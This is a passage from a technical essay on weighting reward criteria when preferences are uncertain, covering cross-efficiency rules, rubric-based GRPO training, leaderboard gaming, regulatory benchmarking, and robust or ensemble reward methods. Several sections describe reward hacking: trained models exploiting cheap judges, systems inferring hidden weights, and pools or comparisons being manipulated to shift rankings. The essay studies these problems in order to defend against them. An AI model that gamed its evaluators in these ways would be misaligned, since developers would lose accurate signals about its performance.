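Adding a different output, E, with scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.9, exploits the aggressive rule. It changes the original total to $2.3 - 0.4w_1$, so the rule now puts all the weight on correctness, (1, 0, 0). X then wins instead of Y, and E comes last with a score of 0.

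| Pool | Benevolent weighting | Winner | Aggressive weighting | Winner | Winner under the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | (1, 0, 0) | X | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Y | X |
| X, Y, Z, D | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Y | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | Z | X |
| X, Y, Z, E | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Y and E tied | (1, 0, 0) | X | X |

The central rules don't use the pool, so adding D or E doesn't change their weights, though their choice may still be wrong. If the true weighting is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Y is the best output. In that case, adding D improves the benevolent rule's result by accident and adding E makes the aggressive rule's result worse, even though neither output is evidence of what people value.

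The two rules differ in who gains from such an addition. Let $c$ be the weighting a rule picked before output $a$ joined the pool, $c'$ the one it picks afterwards, and $T$ the original pool's total. Under the benevolent rule,

$$T(c) \ge T(c') \quad \text{and} \quad T(c') + c' \cdot a \ge T(c) + c \cdot a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c' \cdot a \ge c \cdot a$$

Changing the benevolent weights therefore never lowers an output's own score, and D's doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Under the aggressive rule the inequalities reverse, so changing the weights never raises an output's own score, and E's falls from 0.6 to 0. Adding an output like E can only benefit someone who has another output in the pool.

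In best-of-N sampling, one model produces the whole pool and the user sees only the winner, so including E does not put the model at a disadvantage. A developer who compares outputs from competing companies has a similar problem if one company can enter several systems and let one of them lose.

Training on groups of outputs is different because every output counts. GRPO reinforces outputs that score above their group's average and discourages the rest. With D in the group, the benevolent weights give D 0.60 against an average of 0.56, so training reinforces D. Under the centroid, D would score 0.42 against an average of 0.53, and training would discourage it. As D-like outputs become more common, they also shift the benevolent weights further in their favor. In a large pool with the same average scores as X, Y and Z, the weights switch once about 22% of outputs are like D.

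Under the aggressive rule, by contrast, E scores 0 against an average of 0.48, so training makes it rarer and its effect on the weights fades. In this respect the aggressive rule is the safer of the two for group training, although its weights could swing back and forth as the system adapts. These results are calculations for one small group, and no experiment has trained a language model with either rule.

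Developers already use training methods in which the pool affects how much each criterion counts. It happens even with fixed weights, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show for ordinary GRPO. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between criterion $i$ and the training signal is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that criterion's reward across the outputs and $\sigma$ is that of the total. Take two criteria with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their correlations with the signal are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the system learns almost entirely from the second.

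Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually produced some outputs with no Japanese in them. A judge model preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers gave both criteria the same spread within each group, the figure rose to 68.8%. This change prevents the more variable criterion from dominating, but each criterion's influence still depends on the current group.

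Other methods deliberately set weights from the pool of outputs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes two, POW3R and DIVA, which give more weight to criteria on which the current outputs differ. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes criteria that every current output satisfies. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards criteria that the system keeps failing, which is a little like the aggressive rule's preference for criteria on which the pool scores badly. Using the pool is better justified in these methods than in the benevolent and aggressive rules, because a criterion that every output meets can't help the system learn which output to imitate.

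There is limited evidence on whether they are easy to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical questions with POW3R, using a cheap judge for the reward and a stronger one to check progress on a separate test. Late in training, the model scored 27.0% with the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for a model trained with ordinary fixed weights. The cheap judge also credited more criteria that the stronger one rejected. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the system is learning to game. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one method, at its default settings, and one subject.

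Yazdani and colleagues found a benefit from using the current outputs differently. Their method treats criteria like exam questions, estimating how difficult each one is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, and it updates these estimates as the system changes. A model trained this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the rubric criteria than one trained on a fixed weighted sum. But this measure can't show a decline in something the rubric leaves out.

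### Influencing which comparisons people make

The central rules ignore the pool, but they depend on the comparisons. Suppose people also compare P with an output V that scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, and prefer V. Then

$$U(V) - U(P) = -0.2w_1 + 0.2w_2 + 0.2w_3 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_1 \le w_2 + w_3$$

Correctness can now have at most half the weight. The compatible set loses the corner (1, 0, 0) and shrinks to a triangle with centroid (0.444, 0.278, 0.278). Under this weighting, Y scores 0.58, Z 0.53 and X 0.51, so the winner under the centroid changes from X to Y.

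If people answered honestly, this change is an improvement. No weighting that gives correctness half the weight or less puts X alone in first place, so the new comparison rules out the old winner. But the result depends on someone choosing to ask for that comparison, and a company that wanted X to win would benefit from making sure nobody compared P with V.

Error-free answers to a well-chosen question can also mislead, because they can move the centroid away from the true weighting even though they never remove that weighting from the compatible set. Suppose the true weighting is (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), under which X is the best output, and the centroid currently picks X. People then compare P with a new output that scores 0.5, 0.76 and 0.76, and they slightly prefer the new output, by 0.617 to 0.610. Their answer correctly implies that correctness has at most 56.5% of the weight, but it removes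 so much of one side of the compatible set that the centroid moves to about (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) and wrongly picks Y.

The benevolent and aggressive rules also have this weakness because they choose from the same set. For instance, after people prefer V to P, the benevolent rule produces a tie between (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). The first weighting ranks Y highest and the second ranks Z highest, so the winner depends on how the developer's software breaks the tie.

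A system can influence the comparisons without anyone intending it, because developers often collect preferences on outputs the system generated. If it stops producing answers that sacrifice some correctness for clarity and caution, people never get to say whether they would like such answers.

Public leaderboards show how much the choice of comparisons can matter. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

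Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Some versions may have been better than others, so some of Meta's gain may be real.

The site also showed some companies' models to users far more often than others. The highest daily rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for developers such as the nonprofit Allen AI. Companies whose models appeared in more contests got more data on what voters like. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on the related test Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also estimate that the organisers quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although the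 official list of retired models had only 47. Removing models can violate the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry fit and make the remaining scores less reliable.

Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks models by overall votes rather than weighted criteria, so the study doesn't test a central rule. It does show that companies will exploit control over submissions and comparisons when a ranking matters to them.

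### Evidence from regulated industries

Electricity networks have a longer history of gaming efficiency scores. A local network is usually a monopoly, so a regulator limits what it can charge, often after comparing its costs with those of other networks. In *Benchmarking and regulation*, Agrell and Bogetoft (2013) list the methods used in 15 European countries, five of which used DEA, sometimes alongside other techniques. They warn that firms may collude if the regulator has few firms to compare.

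*Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking* (Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt, 2004) surveyed eight electricity regulators. All eight had met possible attempts to influence the benchmarking method, including the choice of variables and their weights, and all had seen firms shift costs between activities. Jamasb and colleagues point out that deciding what counts as gaming takes some judgment, since nobody can observe a firm's motives directly.

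Jamasb and colleagues estimated what such behaviour could be worth by simulating it with data on 28 electricity utilities in the northeastern United States. They used ordinary DEA with constant returns to scale, which assumes that a firm's size does not itself affect its efficiency. The only input was operating cost, and the outputs were electricity delivered, number of customers and network length. A hypothetical regulator used the scores to set allowed revenue for five years.

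| Simulated change | Effect on the efficiency score | Effect on allowed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 5 inflates its costs by 5% | Falls from 67.6% to 64.3% | Up 3.6% |
| Firm 3 merges with firm 5 | The merged firm scores 91.5% | Up 10.1%, or about $59 million |
| The regulator fixes the output weights | Firm 3 falls from 100% to 87.4% | Down 7.5% for firm 3 |

The merger is the closest parallel to adding D or E. Firm 3 was one of four firms with a perfect score, so merging it removed a benchmark for the other firms. Firm 1 took no part in the merger, yet its score rose from 57.6% to 67.3%. The merged firm also looked much more efficient than its two parts had together, although neither had changed how it worked.

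Inflating costs makes a firm look worse, but it also raises the cost base from which the regulator calculates revenue. A ranking has no such payment formula, so this result doesn't carry over to AI outputs. Firms would have reason to lobby over the fixed weights, because under them firm 3 lost 7.5% of its allowed revenue, while firm 4 kept its perfect score and lost nothing.

These were calculations, and the utilities didn't behave this way. Agrell and Teusch (2020), in *Predictability and strategic behavior under frontier regulation*, looked for actual cases in Norway. The Norwegian regulator also used DEA with constant returns to scale, with total cost as the input and customers, high-voltage lines and substations as the outputs. After a reform in 2013, it judged 112 local distributors against only seven frontier firms. Because it had also begun to average data over five years, firms could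 predict fairly well which seven those would be.

Agrell and Teusch show how firms can gain by merging, using an example of four invented firms with equal costs. Each firm produces two outputs, in the amounts (1, 3), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1). If the first two merge, their average output is (1, 2.5). The merged firm is 88% efficient if the first firm remains as a benchmark, but 100% efficient if that benchmark is removed because of the merger. The third firm already scored 100% and the fourth stays at 50%, so the merged firm gains relative to both.

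Only one of the 13 mergers studied involved frontier firms. It combined three firms, two of which had been on the frontier, into a company called Norgesnett. The change of benchmark alone should have raised Norgesnett's measured efficiency by about 4%, compared with about 1% for other distributors. Unusually, the three firms weren't neighbours, and the researchers' model predicted that merging would make them slightly less efficient. The regulator's measure of Norgesnett's efficiency rose from 102.4% to 105.8% in the year after the merger, then fell back to 102.5%.

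This is consistent with a strategic merger, but firms merge for many reasons and one case isn't conclusive. Agrell and Teusch conclude that the behaviour is rare and that the regulator should screen mergers instead of replacing its method. Neither study uses cross-efficiency or a secondary goal, so neither tests the benevolent, aggressive or neutral rule. They show that changing the comparison group can be worth a lot of money. This seems uncommon when it requires merging companies, but generating an extra output costs far less than merging two electricity networks.

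### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against additions like D and E is to fix the weights before seeing the pool. A central rule does this automatically. A developer who still wanted the benevolent rule could compute its weights once on a reference set of outputs and keep them.

The drawback of fixed weights is that they give the system a stable target. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on science questions with a fixed rubric, the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score on a separate test fell 21.5 points from its peak. Fixed weights also become less useful as the system improves because, as *MetaRubric* points out, criteria it has already mastered keep their share of the reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) addresses this by training the model that writes the rubrics along with the model that answers the questions,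 but this gives up the protection of fixed criteria.

A system can learn to exploit a judge even when the weights are hidden. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, the judge sees a rubric and a source passage that the answering model never sees. The model therefore can't copy the passage or address the rubric directly, but the reward still reveals which answers the judge scores highly. With three criteria, a system that knew the criterion scores and totals of two outputs could usually work out all the weights. Training can produce exploitation without that calculation, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' models, which saw only the questions during training.

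Secrecy is more useful against people who submit outputs only occasionally, but even then it has drawbacks, as Agrell and Teusch note for regulation. German electricity regulators don't give firms the full data, which makes the benchmark firms harder to identify in advance. But this also makes it harder for firms to learn from the best performers, and can make the regulation seem less legitimate. People affected by an AI ranking would likewise find it harder to challenge weights they can't see.

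Removing duplicates stops somebody from adding copies of a helpful output, but D and E aren't copies of anything. A stronger filter removes an output if there is another output that it doesn't beat under any compatible weighting. D never beats Y, and neither does E, which ties with Y at two corners and loses at the other two. The filter therefore removes D and E before the developer computes the pool's total, and keeps X, Y and Z.

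Even this filter can be manipulated. An output with scores of 0.4, 0.95 and 0.6 passes because it beats Y under equal weights. Adding that output to X, Y and Z still moves the benevolent choice to (1/2, 1/2, 0), where Y beats the new output and wins. As long as the weights depend on the pool, a filter can make manipulation harder but can't rule it out.

Duplicate criteria also distort the weighting. If a rubric has three slightly different criteria for clear language, clarity has three times the intended weight.

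The developer can also draw a new weighting at random from the compatible set for each prompt. The pool can't affect the draw, and the system can't rely on any one weighting being used. But because weighted scores are linear, an output's average score over uniform draws equals its score under the centroid. A system that maximises its average score therefore has the same incentive as it would under the centroid. Any extra protection has to come from the noise or from how the developer uses the scores.

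Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues propose, ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, and this noise does seem to help. All outputs for the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. On average, dropout doesn't change the direction of the training signal before GRPO rescales it. But the signal becomes noisiest for outputs whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of tricks that exploit only one criterion.

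| Share of criteria dropped | Medical test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The scores are percentages from the stronger judge late in training, for the largest of three models. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical questions did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. Dropout also only slowed the decline, and in the science run the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped. The researchers had one training run per setting and describe their explanation as an intuition.

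Dropping similar criteria together gave better results. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Treating them as one block raises that to 50%.

Rubric dropout is the closest test of random weights, but it chooses which criteria to keep without using people's comparisons. It always keeps at least three, but in a long rubric it could still drop the criterion that the comparisons show matters most. A draw from the compatible set always fits the comparisons, so in the running example it never gives correctness less than a third of the weight.

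Random weights have a clearer disadvantage in best-of-N sampling. The centroid always selects X from the original pool, but random draws select it only 56.7% of the time. If every compatible weighting is equally likely to be the true one, X has an average value of 0.63, while the randomly chosen winner averages 0.59. Users would also sometimes get a different answer to the same question for no reason they could see.

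None of these measures protects the choice of comparisons. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards protect it by publishing every submitted score, limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time, and choosing contests to reduce uncertainty about the ranking. A developer could similarly have someone with no stake in the result choose the pairs, and could ask directly about outputs like X and Y when the existing comparisons don't settle their order. But the system would still have written most of the candidates. Adding answers from other systems or from people would widen the choice, but it would use some of the labelling budget on answers unlike those the system gives.

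## Deciding without picking a single weighting

A developer can compare outputs without first choosing one of the compatible weightings. Each output then has a range of scores, one for each weighting in the set, and the developer has to decide how to compare the ranges. Several methods do this, and they differ on X, Y and Z.

### Four ways to compare X, Y and Z

Let $C$ be the compatible set and $U_w(x)$ the score of output $x$ under the weighting $w$. The most optimistic method credits each output with its highest possible score:

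$$\max_x \max_{w \in C} U_w(x)$$

Ordinary DEA is similarly generous, since it scores each unit with the weights that suit it best. A cautious developer can use each output's lowest possible score instead:

$$\max_x \min_{w \in C} U_w(x)$$

Another form of caution looks at regret. For each output, the developer finds the weighting under which it falls furthest behind the best output in the pool, and then picks the output whose largest regret is smallest:

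$$\min_x \max_{w \in C} \Big[\max_y U_w(y) - U_w(x)\Big]$$

Finally, the developer can assume a probability distribution over the compatible set and pick the output most likely to rank first. The table uses a uniform distribution.

| Method | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.650 | X |
| Lowest score | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.400 | Y |
| Largest regret | 0.167 | 0.400 | 0.400 | X |
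| Share of weightings that rank it first | 56.7% | 29.8% | 13.5% | X |

The first three rows can be computed from the four corners of the set alone, because regret, like the scores, is largest at a corner. Averaging each output's score over the set gives the same ranking as using the centroid, so it would not add a fifth method.

The two cautious methods favor different outputs because X and Y get their lowest scores under different weightings. Y scores lowest at (1/2, 0, 1/2), where X scores 0.55, and X scores lowest under equal weights, where Y scores 0.60. Regret compares outputs under the same weighting. If only correctness matters, Y is 0.4 worse than X, whereas X is never more than 0.167 worse than the best output. So a developer who fears a low score picks Y, and one who fears passing over a much better output picks X.

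The lowest score has the same weakness as the benevolent and aggressive rules. If a stricter judge gives every output 0.2 less for correctness, the lowest scores become 0.37 for X and 0.30 for both Y and Z, so X ranks first. Regret doesn't change, because the gaps between outputs stay the same. The lowest score is therefore a sensible guide only when the absolute score matters, for instance when answers below a certain score are dangerous.

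Regret has a different problem. It depends on how the developer scales the weights. Suppose the developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and expresses the other weights relative to it, so that equal weights become (1, 1, 1). Every weighting still ranks the outputs the same way. But X's regret under equal weights triples to 0.5, while Y's largest regret remains 0.4, so the developer now chooses Y.

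Making the weights add up to 1 assumes that a perfect output is worth the same under every weighting. Fixing the weight on correctness instead means measuring regret in points of correctness. I think making the weights add up to 1 is easier to defend when full marks have a clear meaning, but people's comparisons don't support either choice.

The first-place shares also depend on how the developer draws the weights. If the weights on clarity and caution are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, relative to a weight of 1 on correctness, X ranks first only 30.5% of the time, Y 49.5% and Z 20.0%. Both distributions are uniform and cover the same weightings, but they favour different outputs. Ruiz and Sirvent describe a 2012 method that applies this kind of calculation to cross-efficiency. It also requires a choice of distribution, and its developers used both uniform and normal ones.

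An output's regret also depends on which other outputs are in the pool. If P joins X, Y and Z, P's largest regret is 0.2, so X is still the choice. If someone then adds an output G with scores of 0, 1 and 1, G scores 0.67 under equal weights. This raises X's largest regret to 0.23, and the choice switches to P. G itself can't win, because its regret is 0.9 if only correctness matters. An output's highest and lowest scores don't depend on the other outputs, so they can't be manipulated in this way.

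### Conclusions that every weighting supports

A more modest approach is to report only the preferences that hold under every compatible weighting. Arcidiacono and colleagues call these preferences "necessary". In their example of ten countries rated on democracy, the analyst's three comparisons and the ratings together settle 22 of the 45 pairs. Japan, for instance, always ranks above every country except Taiwan. The order of the other 23 pairs depends on which compatible weighting is used.

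For an unsettled pair, the analyst can look at a value function that supports one of the orders. One such function puts Malaysia above Singapore entirely because of its higher political participation score (4.44 versus 2.78), and the analyst can ask whether that is a good enough reason. No pair among X, Y and Z is settled, so here the approach gives a developer questions to ask but no ranking.

Salo and Punkka (2011), in *Ranking Intervals and Dominance Relations for Ratio-Based Efficiency Analysis*, use the same idea in efficiency analysis. One unit dominates another if it is at least as efficient under all permitted weights and more efficient under some. They also calculate the best and worst rank that each unit can reach. For weighted scores, the best rank of output $x$ is

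$$\min_{w,z}\; 1 + \sum_{y \ne x} z_y \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_w(y) \le U_w(x) + z_y, \quad z_y \in \{0, 1\}, \quad w \in C$$

Output $y$ can beat $x$ only if $z_y$ is 1 rather than 0, and each $z_y$ equal to 1 lowers $x$ by one place. The program finds $x$'s best rank by choosing the weighting with the fewest $z_y$ equal to 1. A similar program finds the worst rank.

Checking the corners is enough to compare two outputs, but not to find an output's range of ranks. In the pool of P, X, Y and Z, P ranks second at all four corners. But it ranks first at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with 0.60 against 0.55 for each of the others, and third at (0.61, 0.39, 0), behind Y and X, so its range is first to third. The other three can each rank anywhere from first to fourth.

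Ranking ranges and dominance give different information, because two units' ranges can overlap even when one dominates the other. In Salo and Punkka's six-unit example, one unit always ranks third or fourth and another ranks between fourth and sixth, but the first is more efficient than the second under every permitted set of weights.

Salo and Punkka applied the method to the twelve departments of a technical university. Members of a ten-person committee each stated how much they valued 44 kinds of output, such as degrees and publications, and the permitted weights were all the weighted averages of their answers. Three departments had a perfect score of 1 in ordinary DEA. One could rank as low as seventh, while the other two never ranked below fourth. A department that scored 0.97 never ranked below fourth either, so a perfect DEA score was a poor guide to how a department would rank under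 other people's weights.

The committee members represented departments, so some may have chosen weights to favour their own. Salo and Punkka therefore limited any one person's share of the mixture to 50%, and the results barely changed. A developer could build a set of weightings from individual raters in the same way, with a similar limit on each rater's share.

### Agreement between the two rules is weak evidence

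Ruiz and Sirvent give an example where it would be a mistake to trust a ranking because the benevolent and aggressive rules agree. They ranked 18 Chinese cities using two inputs and three outputs. The two rules produced the same order, except that cities 5 and 13 swapped places, as did cities 11 and 17. Both rules ranked city 2 first, city 6 second and city 10 third.

They then calculated ranking ranges using a method that Alcaraz and colleagues introduced in 2013. The method covers every combination of weights that the units could choose without lowering their own scores, and finds each unit's best and worst rank by average cross-efficiency. Cities 2, 6 and 10 always take the top three places, but each can come first, second or third. Of the 14 cities that the two rules rank the same, only four are certain to keep that rank.

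No city can move through more than three places, so it is safe to say that city 10 is among the top three, but not to say which city is best.

The four-unit example from efficiency analysis has the same problem. A ties with C under the aggressive rule and trails it under the benevolent and neutral rules. But if A uses the weights (0, 0.2), B uses (0.0625, 0.1875) and C uses (0.1875, 0.0625), A leads C by 0.75 to 0.675. These weights all leave the units' own scores unchanged. The benevolent and aggressive rules choose weights that give the other units the highest and lowest total score, but those weights don't necessarily give any particular unit its highest or lowest rank.

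Combining the ranges into a single ranking again requires a rule. Akbarian (2014), in *A new DEA ranking system based on interval Cross Efficiency*, calculates each unit's highest and lowest score under every other unit's weights, then combines these intervals into one ranking. Applied to the seven university departments that Nasseri and Kiaei used, the method puts department 3 first, whereas the benevolent, aggressive and neutral rules all put department 6 first. Akbarian prefers department 3 to department 6 "to a degree of" 56.55%, but that figure measures how far the two intervals overlap, not the share of weights that favour department 3.

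### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

Lazzati and Metelli put the cautious approach into a general form. They start with the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards that fit the feedback, which for weighted scores is the compatible set. As mentioned earlier, they define the loss according to how the developer will use the reward. If $L(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when $r$ is the true reward, their choice is

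$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

and the loss that remains,

$$I = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

measures how uninformative the feedback is for that purpose. If $I$ is small, the feedback is good enough, even if many rewards still fit. If it is too large, the developer needs more feedback or has to accept weaker guarantees.

When the goal is to choose the best output, the loss is regret, so the comparisons of P, Q and R have an uninformativeness of 0.167 for choosing among X, Y and Z. The developer can lower this to 0.12 by choosing at random, returning X 70% of the time, Y 25% and Z 5%, which makes the expected regret 0.12 at every corner. This protects the average over many similar prompts more than it protects any single user, who might still get Z when only correctness matters.

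Choosing at random can also risk a larger loss than always taking one action. Lazzati and Metelli describe two possible rewards. Under the first, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Under the second, they are worth $1 - \Delta$ and 1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing each action half the time, but when $\Delta$ is small, this has a larger worst-case loss than always taking the first action. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the even mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true, while the first action never loses more than 0.1. The best mixture takes the first action 10 times out of 11 and loses at most about 0.09.

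The safest reward to use may not fit the feedback. Suppose there are three actions and two rewards that fit, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The third action scores 0.5 less than the best action under either reward, while each of the others could score 1 less. The safest reward therefore ranks the third action first, but neither of the two rewards does so, and no mixture of them ranks it first without a tie.

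Something similar can happen with AI outputs. Suppose the developer has outputs X, Y and Z and adds M, which scores 0.77, 0.37 and 0.27. M doesn't rank first under any weighting, but its largest regret is only 0.13, the smallest in the pool. A developer who chose any single compatible weighting would therefore reject M.

Lazzati and Metelli call the safest reward a "Chebyshev centre", but they use the term differently from the earlier comparison of central rules. They mean the point that minimises the distance to the furthest member of the set, and this point can lie outside the set. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing this point can at best halve the largest error that an arbitrary compatible reward could cause.

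### The Rob-ReL algorithm

No single algorithm solves every version of this problem, so Lazzati and Metelli developed Rob-ReL for one version, estimating how much better one way of behaving is than another. Rob-ReL first estimates how often each way of behaving leads to each situation, then finds the largest difference in value, $M$, and the smallest, $m$, that any compatible reward allows. It returns their midpoint, $(M + m)/2$, which can be wrong by at most $(M - m)/2$.

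X's lead over Y can range from −0.167 to 0.4. The method would therefore estimate that X is better by 0.117, with an error of at most 0.283, so either could be better.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, Rob-ReL comes as close as desired to the best possible guarantee. The data and computing time it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They assume that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

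In one small illustrative experiment, an agent drives for five steps along a three-lane road and can pass a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm isn't given these values, but it has six pieces of feedback consistent with them: a demonstration, two comparisons of ways of driving and three comparisons of particular trips. It has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

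The feedback allows any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while a reward chosen arbitrarily from those that fit the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The actual error was 0.19. The run used exact information about the road and the two ways of driving, so it didn't test how well the method works with estimates from limited data.

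The guarantee also requires the set to contain the true reward. A developer can make $I$ smaller by assuming more about how people choose, for example that a demonstration is perfect rather than just good. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this reduces the error the developer can measure but risks a larger error that nobody can measure. With noisy comparisons, the result also depends on the cut-off for a good enough fit, as it does for the benevolent and aggressive rules.

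### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) apply similar caution to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They assume that the designer chose the written reward because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. If $w^*$ is the true weighting, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward $\tilde{w}$ is proportional to

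$$e^{\beta V(\tilde{w};\, w^*)}$$

where $V(\tilde{w}; w^*)$ is the true value of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer chooses well. Working backwards with Bayes' rule gives a distribution over true weightings. The agent then draws a sample of them and picks the plan with the best worst-case value.

The main illustration is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava. The training maps contain no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence of how bad lava is. Some of the sampled weightings make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it. An agent that took the written reward literally might walk straight through it.

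Preference data can leave the same kind of gap. If people only compare equally cautious outputs, their choices don't show how much weight to put on caution. The method's weakness is that it can't tell lava from a harmless new surface, so the robot may take a long detour around both.

### Choosing the next comparison

Asking people another question is often better than preparing for the worst answer. An obvious strategy is to ask the question that is sure to remove the largest part of the compatible set. Lazzati and Metelli propose asking the one that is sure to reduce $I$ the most. If $I_a$ is the uninformativeness after the answer $a$, they choose the question $q$ that solves

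$$\max_q \min_a \,(I - I_a)$$

The table applies both strategies to X, Y and Z. It includes the comparison of P with V, whose answer changed the centroid's choice in the last section. The second column shows how much of the set the less helpful answer would remove, and the third shows the largest regret that could remain if the developer has to return one output.

| Question | Share of the set removed, at least | Remaining regret, at most |
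|---|---|---|
| X or Y? | 33.5% | 0.100 |
| Y or Z? | 37.5% | 0.167 |
| X or Z? | 22.0% | 0.160 |
| P or V? | 25.0% | 0.167 |

Comparing Y with Z shrinks the set most but may not reduce the largest regret. If people prefer Y, equal weights are still possible, and under them X would be 0.167 behind Y. Comparing X with Y removes slightly less of the set but cuts the largest regret to 0.1 whichever answer people give. A developer who wants to choose among these three outputs should therefore ask people to compare X with Y. One who expects to rank many different outputs later may have more reason to shrink the set.

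If people prefer V to P, X still has the smallest maximum regret, even though none of the remaining weightings ranks it alone in first place.

Finding good questions is harder when the reward model is a neural network. A common approach is to train several models and ask people about the outputs where the models disagree. This helps only if disagreement shows where the models are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Gleave and Irving tried the approach in 2022 with reward models for language and found that it did no better than picking comparisons at random. The models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors.

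### Several reward models instead of one

A group of reward models trained on the same task is called an ensemble. It is the nearest practical equivalent of keeping the whole compatible set. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the models' scores. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

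$$\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma^2$ is the variance across the models, and the developer chooses $\lambda$. The cautious versions reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns higher scores without producing better answers.

If the four corners of the compatible set were the members of an ensemble, the rules would give these scores:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
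|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.521 | X |
| Mean minus the variance | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.510 | X |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.527 | 0.538 | 0.500 | Y |
| Lowest score | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.400 | Y |

The choice switches from X to Y when $\lambda$ reaches about 1.6, so the developer still has to decide how cautious to be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

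$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the models' scores $r$. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who shifts probability towards the models that give low scores, subject to a penalty set by $\beta$. When the penalty is very high, the opponent changes nothing and the formula gives the mean. When it is near zero, the formula gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$.

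That suggests a way to set $\lambda$. RLHF already uses a coefficient, $\beta$, to penalize drift from the starting model, and Hahami and colleagues propose giving $\lambda$ the same value. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal, so this is more a convenient default than an answer to how cautious a developer should be.

The variance rule can also be too pessimistic. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives X a score of 0.40, which is lower than X's score at any corner, while the exact formula gives 0.52. The variance estimate is also unreliable for small ensembles, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

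Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula from a different but standard way of reasoning about uncertain rewards. This version reverses the signs, so it raises an output's score when the models disagree. Caution therefore has to be justified by the expectation that a system will seek out and exploit the errors that raise its score, not by uncertainty alone.

### Errors that every member shares

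An ensemble helps only with mistakes that differ between its members. Afrin and Shihab describe a simple case in which each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred judges are still worth slightly less than two.

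The judges' scores can't reveal a shared error either. If all the judges overrate an answer by 0.2, they give the same scores, and disagree by the same amount, as they would if the answer were 0.2 better and they hadn't overrated it. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that some errors persist in every member of an ensemble, even when the models come from different pretraining runs.

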